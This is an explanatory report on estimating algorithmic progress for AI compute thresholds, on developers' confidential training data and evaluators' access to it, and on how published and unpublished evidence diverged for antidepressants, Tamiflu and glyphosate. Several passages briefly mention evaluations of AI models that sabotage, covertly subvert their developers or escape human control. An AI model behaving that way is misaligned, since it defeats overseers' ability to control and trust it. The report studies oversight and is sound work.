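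Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the benchmark. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what post-training adds. The index MIRI used has many recent tests, including some of software tool use, which few developers had in mind two years earlier. Older models therefore do badly on it, which makes progress look fast. Some developers may also train their models specifically to score well on popular tests.

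Reasoning models are a further complication. Because they work through a problem at length before answering, they can need less training compute but use more compute each time they run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares them at their highest settings and does not count the extra running cost. The author argues that this cost is usually too small to stop a malicious user. The commenter thought it significant, at least for tasks of current economic value.

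Prices provide a rough check on estimates of algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites evidence that the price of using a model with a given capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. When the estimate accounts for hardware, the gain from better methods is close to the threefold gain in the 2024 study. This is some evidence for the lower estimates, though it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

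The most awkward problem is that some gains depend on scale. If a new method saves more compute in large models than in small ones, there is no single value of g. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this by comparing one series of ever larger modern models with two baselines. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so its yearly growth is zero. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that gains were the same at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this.

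### What the disagreement does to a threshold

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a review body that wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to track the same capability has to lower it to 10^25/g^2 FLOP after two years.

| Source of g | Fall in compute needed each year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
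| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

The highest of these thresholds is 400 times the lowest. A single server with eight of the chips in the earlier example, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 11 years to reach the highest threshold. It would reach the lowest in about ten days, so inspectors would have to consider equipment as small as a single server.

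More frequent reviews would limit the error, which compounds over time. After six months, the 3-fold and 60-fold rates give thresholds of about 5.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24, which differ by a factor of only 4.5. The body could then base a new projection on the most efficient model it can find, instead of extending the old one.

The estimates suit different purposes, so taking a midpoint between them would be a mistake. A threshold that follows the leading models hardly depends on g. If a cap is meant to stop developers from reproducing a dangerous capability that already exists, catch-up is the relevant measure, and the review body should take the double-digit figures seriously even though they are noisy.

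The case for a double-digit figure is weaker for a cap on capabilities that nobody has reached yet. MIRI measured catch-up while leading developers were building ever larger models that others could copy. If the cap worked, developers would have no model above it to learn from. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation can reproduce an existing capability with little compute, but does not let a developer exceed the best existing models with the same compute.

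A cap on compute might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could slow progress substantially if most gains appear only at large scale. Barnett found that about half of the 36 improvements he studied would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

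These findings are compatible. Barnett counted how many improvements researchers could have developed under a cap, not how much each one improved efficiency. He estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a strict cap would have allowed them. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's largest compute savings came later, in much bigger models. A cap could therefore let researchers invent new methods but prevent developers from getting the full benefit.

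### What developers' data could settle

Developers could remove much of the uncertainty about compute by supplying the figures. A reviewer who knew the length and utilisation of the invented run would not have to guess whether it crossed 10^26 FLOP. Figures for post-training would fill the largest gap in the public record, and reviewers could use them to check whether it is still reasonable to ignore post-training, as most studies have to. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* assumes that post-training accounts for less than a tenth of pre-training compute in the vast majority of the models it covers, but notes that Grok 4 used much more.

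Companies' internal records of training runs could also improve the estimates of g. Researchers could infer k from several developers' model families instead of from 12 Llama models. Controlled comparisons of old and new methods at large scale would test whether the projection by Gundlach and colleagues holds, and would avoid the selection problem that Whitfill describes, because the same developer would run both methods. Developers also know which of their own models they distilled.

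A review body could not determine the industry-wide minimum even with complete data from the leading developers. Barnett's results suggest that many useful improvements need little compute, so they could come from a university or a small company that the body has not asked for data.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data, because they concern what the threshold is supposed to do. Developers' records cannot settle which capability is dangerous enough to matter, how much weight each benchmark deserves, which older method should serve as the baseline, or whether a distilled model's total should include its teacher's compute. Including the teacher's compute makes a small copy of a large model count as a large training run. Otherwise, the threshold has to be low enough to cover the copy based on its own compute.

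In a post for Epoch AI, a researcher who worked on the 2024 study guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Over two years, that interval alone would put the threshold anywhere between 2.5 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP. He says his answer might change from day to day.

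## What do AI developers know that is not public, and who may already see it?

A few outsiders have seen some of the records that would narrow these estimates. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's list of what it could see, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, improvements in chip utilisation, and training compute in many areas of work. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

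### What the records contain

The simplest record is the accounting log of a training run, which lets a reviewer replace the guesses in the hardware method with measurements. The reviewer still has to decide which jobs belong to the model. Engineers restart runs that crash, branch off from saved copies and test settings in smaller runs first, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about which jobs to count.

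Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate from outside. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies when a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from some of them. If it generates four attempts of equal length for every one it learns from, each token it learns from takes about 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter. An outsider who applied the rule of six to the training tokens, without knowing how many attempts the developer discarded, would underestimate the total by more than half.

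Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, raises a similar problem. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP to write five trillion tokens. That equals the EU's threshold, before counting any compute used to train the new model. Only the developer knows how much of its training text is synthetic.

Developers also keep scaling-law fits. They train a series of small models with one method, fit a curve to the errors, and use the curve to predict how a large model will do. In a simple version, the error above the unavoidable minimum is a/C^s, where C is the training compute, a depends on the method and s is the slope. If a new method lowers a and leaves s unchanged, the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of

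(a_old / a_new)^(1/s)

Suppose the new method lowers a by 10 per cent. The compute saving is about 8-fold if the slope is 0.05 and about 3-fold if it is 0.1. Small differences in error can therefore correspond to large savings in compute, and converting one into the other requires the slope. If the slope changes too, the saving depends on scale, which is the problem Gundlach and colleagues ran into.

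In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared old and new methods directly in a public controlled experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP per model, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, close to the 2.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. But 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the EU's threshold. A frontier developer could run the same experiment at thousands of times the scale, using its own unpublished recipes and data, to find out whether the gains grow with size.

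Records of failed runs are the least visible. A reviewer can use them to see how much experimentation a successful method required, which helps in judging whether a small group working under a cap could have found it. They also correct for selective reporting, because a developer that tries 50 changes and reports the best three will appear to understand its methods better than it does. A list of failures is valuable to a rival because the rival can avoid repeating them.

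### Results, plans and methods

The damage from a leak would depend on which of these records got out. Rivals could learn what a company spent from the compute total of a finished run, but that total is much less interesting once a newer model replaces the old one. A plan for the next run is sensitive until the run is over. A method keeps its value until rivals discover it for themselves, which could take years.

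A threshold review depends mainly on past results. The reviewer needs to know how much a developer has cut the compute for a given capability, for example by a factor of four, but not how the developer did it. Developers' plans also help, because a threshold set this year will apply to next year's training runs. Methods matter mostly when the reviewer doubts a result and wants to check that the comparison was fair.

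It is hard to release results without revealing something about methods. If a developer announced that most of its recent gains came from reinforcement learning, rivals would know where to focus their own research. Even so, some facts about recent runs are public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's public report lists three unreleased models by codename and the months their training finished.

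### Why companies keep it secret

Competition is the reason companies give most openly for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a second reason for the redactions in METR's report, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up in AI development would risk showing others how to go faster, and so make the dangers worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

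The roadmap argument is plausible for methods. It is much weaker for the total compute of a model already on sale, because a rival cannot use that figure to build anything. Companies would also have commercial reasons to keep this information secret anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety concerns influence that choice.

Security is another reason, and it applies to whoever receives the data as well as to the developer. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probe its systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A review body that held efficiency data from every leading developer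 would be a much more attractive target.

Contracts can also prevent disclosure. Developers rent chips from cloud companies and license text from publishers, and these agreements commonly include confidentiality clauses. A developer willing to show a reviewer its chip-hours might still need a supplier's permission.

### What the published loss curves add

Two developers have recently published some of this confidential data. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied twelve days later with Anthropic's curve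 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that developers rarely share such data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually guard these metrics as trade secrets.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

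A reviewer cannot calculate g from this graph alone, because loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve. The calculation also requires the training compute of each model and the slope of the scaling law. With those two items, the graph would be direct evidence for a threshold review.

The curve also leaves out post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. He also warns that scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on its training data, which makes companies hard to compare. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to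 HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. This suggests a common test set is at least feasible, though a sample of one company's code is an odd basis for comparing all developers.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities the strongest legal claim to developers' records. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will, so the duty covers some planned training runs. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer must also keep technical documentation on training compute, training time, the main design choices and the data, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

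This documentation covers the accounting log fairly well, but it covers efficiency poorly because it concerns one model at a time and Annex XI does not require a developer to compare an old method with a new one. Article 91 lets the Commission request additional information, but only what it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, so a general survey of algorithmic progress would be hard to justify.

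A better route is through the scientific panel. If the panel submits a substantiated request, the Commission may demand information that the panel needs for its tasks, including advising on the classification of models with systemic risk. The panel could reasonably argue that to give this advice it needs to know how much compute a given capability now takes, but the Commission would still have to judge the request necessary and proportionate. Under Article 92, the Commission may also appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model, with access that can extend to its source code.

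Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The deletion rule protects developers, but it conflicts with the needs of scientific review. The IPCC stores unpublished sources so that somebody can investigate an alleged error years later.

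The same article allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators that provides adequate protection. This provision would not cover an international panel of scientists, because the panel is not a regulator. The Commission could still publish conclusions that reveal no secrets for a panel to cite, but the panel's reviewers would have no right to see the underlying figures.

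### Governments without powers to compel

The British and American governments rely mostly on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that developers make available to it, often before release, but has no statutory power to demand them. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provide for access to major new models before and after release.

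Under these arrangements, government testers can establish what a model can do, which a review body needs to know to identify the capability it wants to cap. But testing a finished model does not reveal how much compute went into it. Testers would need the developer's log to plot the model's capability against compute, and access to the model does not entitle them to see the log.

The American and British governments would find it difficult to pass on any secrets they received. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. British freedom of information law exempts trade secrets and information supplied in confidence, so members of the public could not use it to get the data. Either government could negotiate to share data with an international body, but it would need the developer's consent or a new legal basis.

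California's SB 53 is stronger but narrower. In addition to published reports and incident notices, it requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the law does not require an outside audit. It also does not require efficiency data in any of these documents.

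One of its rules would be useful elsewhere. A developer that redacts a published document to protect a trade secret must describe the redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. A later reviewer could then ask for the full version.

### Evaluators who have seen internal records

At developers' invitation, METR has seen more of their records than any public body is known to have seen. METR's *Featured Research* lists its partnerships and notes that it accepts no payment for them, though companies provide access and free use of their models.

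METR's early reviews concerned safety. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. In a later project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report.

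METR came closer to the subject of algorithmic progress when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The supporting evidence METR lists included internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Among other problems, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a small mistake that mattered more because the sample was small.

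The autumn assessment is the closest existing case to what a threshold review would need. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the two side by side. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL) reports METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that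 catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

The public sentence was arguably true but gave readers a different impression from the full estimate, and outsiders could not have compared the two.

METR's published findings also show how much can depend on a private number. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. If so, better methods and data must account for most of the extra speed, and g must have risen.

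The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far g would have to rise. With its k of 0.168, compute that grows fivefold a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, to capability each year, and better methods add about 0.30. Suppose Anthropic started from these figures and its compute kept growing at the same rate. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast, methods would have to add about 0.81 a year, and g would go from 6 to e^(0.81/0.168), or about 120. If capability grew only 1.3 times as fast, which would not surprise METR, g would be about 16.

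Neither figure is a reliable estimate. Anthropic's index is not the one in the study, its growth in compute is not public, and a company may tune its models to its own benchmarks. But a review body would set very different thresholds depending on whether it used 16 or 120, and METR had historical efficiency data that might have helped the body judge which was closer. Even METR may not have been able to settle the question with those data, since it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information from METR that it considered too sensitive.

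### The embedded evaluators since October 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator that month, and on 15 October it announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. (The assessment of research speed began earlier and was a separate project.)

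The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies, though Anthropic will generally try to share details when they matter enough. METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation protects secrets, but it also prevents METR from combining what it learns at different developers into an estimate for the whole industry.

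Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Accenture's evaluation, which its AI business Faculty will lead, is at an early stage. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it.

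OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs for a defined evaluation, which can include source code, training data and saved copies of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

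METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Data on the same run would be very useful to a threshold review, because little has been published about post-training compute. But METR's agreed access covers samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records, and its assignment does not include the run's total compute.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to attest. This is a sensible way to handle unattributed remarks, and it is more permissive than the IPCC's ban on personal communications. The scope is again safety, as Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with the risk that models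 covertly subvert their developers.

Informal contact is riskier for staff. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, engineers are unlikely to volunteer efficiency data to a review body unless their employer has agreed in writing.

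Writing in a personal capacity before these agreements, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so outsiders would have to trust an evaluator's opaque judgment. Her objection applies less to training compute, which an auditor can add up from logs under an agreed rule, than to algorithmic efficiency, where the public studies show that capable researchers can disagree by a factor of 20 about the same models.

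In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies made a broader promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and lets the companies choose the auditor and negotiate the scope. A company could keep this promise with an audit of its safety controls that does not cover compute.

An international panel could cite anything these evaluators publish, much as the IPCC cites reports from research institutes, but the evaluators' agreements with the companies prevent them from sharing the redacted parts. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A subpoena would compel disclosure, but only American legislators would receive the evidence, and they would not have to share it with anyone else's experts.

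## Do reviews reach different conclusions from published and from unpublished studies?

Reviews often reach different conclusions from published and unpublished studies. The best-documented cases are in medicine and pesticide regulation, where outsiders eventually obtained companies' files and compared them with journal articles. Antidepressants and a flu drug looked less effective in the files than in the published articles. With the weedkiller glyphosate, however, agencies that read the companies' unpublished studies judged it safer than a panel that relied on public evidence did.

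### Antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. Before the trial, it states which result will decide whether the trial succeeded (the primary outcome) and how it will analyse the data. After the trial, it submits the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The FDA's files therefore include the trials that went badly.

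*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) checked the journals against FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The researchers got the older reviews from colleagues, who had obtained them through freedom of information requests, and the newer ones from the FDA's website. They then looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

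| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 74 trials, 31 per cent never appeared in a journal. The published articles reported positive results for 48 of the other 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 positive trials among all 74, or 51 per cent.

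The 11 misleading articles all highlighted a favourable result that was not the primary outcome, and nine omitted the primary outcome. Turner and colleagues could detect this only because the companies had told the FDA in advance what they would measure.

The average advantage of the drugs over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the unfavourable trials or editors had rejected them.

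Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 47 per cent of the other 15, compared with 11 per cent of such trials for the older drugs. The overstatement fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

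In between, leading journals had begun requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 American law had required registration and the reporting of results. The 2022 study attributes much of the improvement to these rules, though it says lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. Enforcement has been weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

However, publication alone is a poor measure of openness. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 52 negative or questionable trials of antidepressants, 25 of which were published in journals. Ten of the 25 articles turned the result positive by dropping or switching outcomes, and another five had abstracts claiming that the treatment worked. Articles on only ten of the 52 trials reported the failure plainly.

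### Tamiflu

Governments bought Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in bulk to prepare for a flu pandemic. The United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 outbreak. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of the official claims for the drug to one 2003 article, which pooled ten trials run by its manufacturer, Roche. The article concluded that Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions.

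The FDA knew of the same ten trials but disagreed. It required the label to say that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications. Although the label was public, the US health department and several other agencies continued to claim that the drug did reduce them.

Doshi and his co-authors belonged to a team at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. An earlier Cochrane review had accepted the 2003 analysis. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials in full, and the team asked Roche for the data.

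Roche offered the data under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data and the agreement itself secret. They could not have told readers where their evidence came from. They declined to sign. That December, Roche publicly promised to release full study reports within days, but it then sent about 3,200 pages covering only parts of the reports on the ten trials.

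A clinical study report is a company's complete record of a trial, including the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables, and can run to thousands of pages. In 2011 the team obtained tens of thousands more pages from the European Medicines Agency through a freedom of information request. For at least 15 trials, the agency did not have the full report either, apparently because it had never asked for it.

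Even with these incomplete files, the team found serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none, and it learned how many trials existed.

Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the similar drug zanamivir, eventually released their reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 107 of them and analysed 46 trials. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer adults taking it reported pneumonia, but nobody had verified these cases, and five trials with a fuller diagnostic form showed no statistically significant difference. Because no trial had defined pneumonia or other complications, the review left open whether the drug reduces them. It also found more nausea and vomiting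 and, in people taking the drug to prevent flu, more psychiatric events.

With full access, reviewers changed their conclusion on hospital admissions, reclassified the effect on complications from established to unknown, and identified more harms. They still found a benefit to symptoms.

The argument continued afterwards. A team that included Joanna Dobson and Stuart Pocock analysed individual patient records from all of Roche's trials in adults. LSHTM's *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions* reports that, among adults with confirmed influenza, the team found fewer complications needing antibiotics and fewer hospital admissions. According to the acknowledgement reproduced by CEBM (2015), Roche paid for the study through a grant to a foundation, and neither had a role in the analysis.

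In *Oseltamivir for influenza* (2015), the Cochrane team replied that its own review had found insufficient evidence of either effect. The reviews differ partly because they counted different patients. Cochrane compared everyone assigned to the drug or to placebo, while Dobson's team reported the benefits for those who turned out to have influenza. The trials identified infected patients partly by a rise in antibodies, which Jefferson and colleagues found in fewer patients on Tamiflu. If the drug affects who counts as infected, the infected patients in the two groups are no longer strictly comparable.

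Later evidence has mostly favoured the sceptics on hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2024) was designed to include several large, independently started trials that earlier reviews had not pooled. Across 15 trials, it found no reduction in hospital admissions with oseltamivir (Tamiflu). I.M. Matters' *Oseltamivir didn't reduce hospitalization risk from influenza, did have adverse effects* (2023) reported this result when the study first came out. According to CIDRAP's *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices*, a later analysis of 73 trials of flu drugs also described oseltamivir's effects as probably marginal, though one expert in that article pointed to observational studies that suggest some benefit against rare outcomes such as death. *Modeling viral shedding and symptom outcomes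 in oseltamivir-treated experimental influenza infection* (February 2026) still describes the drug's clinical benefits as unresolved.

New independent trials could test Roche's data in a way that rereading its files could not.

### What each agency read about glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. In November of that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. IARC works from publicly available evidence. EFSA also used full reports of studies that pesticide companies had commissioned and submitted to get glyphosate approved.

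*Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, by staff of EFSA and of the German agency that drafted the EU's assessment, compares that assessment with IARC's. For cancer in people, both reviews had the same published studies, some of which found an association and some of which did not. IARC considered the positive associations biologically plausible and classed them as "limited evidence". The EU's reviewers considered them weak and implausible, and thought they fell short of "limited evidence". Differences in access to data cannot directly explain this part of the disagreement.

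The difference in evidence may explain more of the disagreement about the animal studies. For the industry's studies of rats and mice, IARC relied on summaries in reports by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an international expert meeting on pesticide residues. The EU's reviewers had the full reports and a larger set of studies. They found mostly negative results and discounted the positive ones as inconsistent and limited to doses too high for the animals to tolerate.

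IARC also had a review article, written partly by industry scientists, with tumour counts from 14 company studies. Its panel declined to rely on the counts because the article left out details such as the animals' survival and how the doses were chosen.

Researchers outside the agencies have since examined more of the companies' data. Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised IARC's panel and later testified for people suing the manufacturer, reanalysed 13 animal studies in 2020. He reported 37 statistically significant tumour findings, but regulators have not changed their view. If IARC had read the full reports in 2015, it would have had more negative studies to weigh, but it might well have reached the same conclusion.

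### Hazard, products and statistics

The distinction between hazard and risk cannot be the main reason the agencies disagreed, although it is a common explanation. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all (hazard), while regulators usually ask how likely harm is at the doses people encounter (risk). But EFSA's statement that glyphosate is unlikely to pose a "carcinogenic hazard" was also about hazard.

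Another explanation is that IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. These products contain other ingredients, such as detergents that help glyphosate enter the plant, and can be more toxic than pure glyphosate. *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides*, from June 2025, cites an experiment in which the product Roundup, even at low concentrations, increased a sign of chromosome damage in human blood cells. The distinction matters much more for tests of DNA damage, where many published studies used products, than for the long-term animal studies, most of which used pure glyphosate.

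*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a 2022 workshop paper, attributes the different conclusions mainly to how the agencies judged the animal evidence, especially which statistical test they trusted, rather than to either of these explanations. A pairwise test compares each group of dosed animals with the undosed group. A trend test asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups.

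Suppose an experiment has four groups of 50 mice, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 of them develop a certain tumour as the dose rises. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the top group and the undosed group about 6 per cent of the time, which is not significant by the usual 5 per cent standard. A trend test on the same mice gives about 2 per cent, which is significant.

According to the workshop paper, EFSA and the EPA cited the lack of significant pairwise results as one reason for discarding positive trends. Under the EPA's own cancer guidelines, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. If reviewers require significance in both, they will miss more real effects.

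Regulators can reasonably reply that they need to ask whether a finding recurs in other studies, because some positive findings occur by chance. If a study examines 20 types of tumour in each sex, chance alone would produce about two positive findings in the 40 tests at the 5 per cent level. In 2022 a US appeals court nevertheless overturned the EPA's conclusion on cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its guidelines, and the EPA withdrew the decision that contained it.

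EFSA found no critical areas of concern in 2023, and the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, reported tumours in rats at doses that included the EU's acceptable daily intake. Later that year a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, after documents from litigation indicated that employees of the manufacturer, Monsanto, had helped write it without acknowledgement. The review's conclusions on cancer rested on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Papers that cited the review appeared to rely on peer-reviewed evidence, but the journal's referees had seen only a summary of those studies.

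### Selective publication and selective submission

Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for plaintiffs in weedkiller cases, counted the tests of DNA damage that the EPA and IARC had used. His 2019 paper in *Environmental Sciences Europe* reports that the EPA relied mostly on companies' unpublished tests, 99 per cent of which were negative. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, in which 83 of 118 tests (70 per cent) were positive. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a 2021 commentary led by Benbrook, reports that EU regulators also relied mostly on company tests.

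Benbrook attributed the split to more than sponsorship. He noted that the EPA looked mainly at pure glyphosate and ordinary exposure through food, while IARC gave weight to commercial products and workers' higher exposure.

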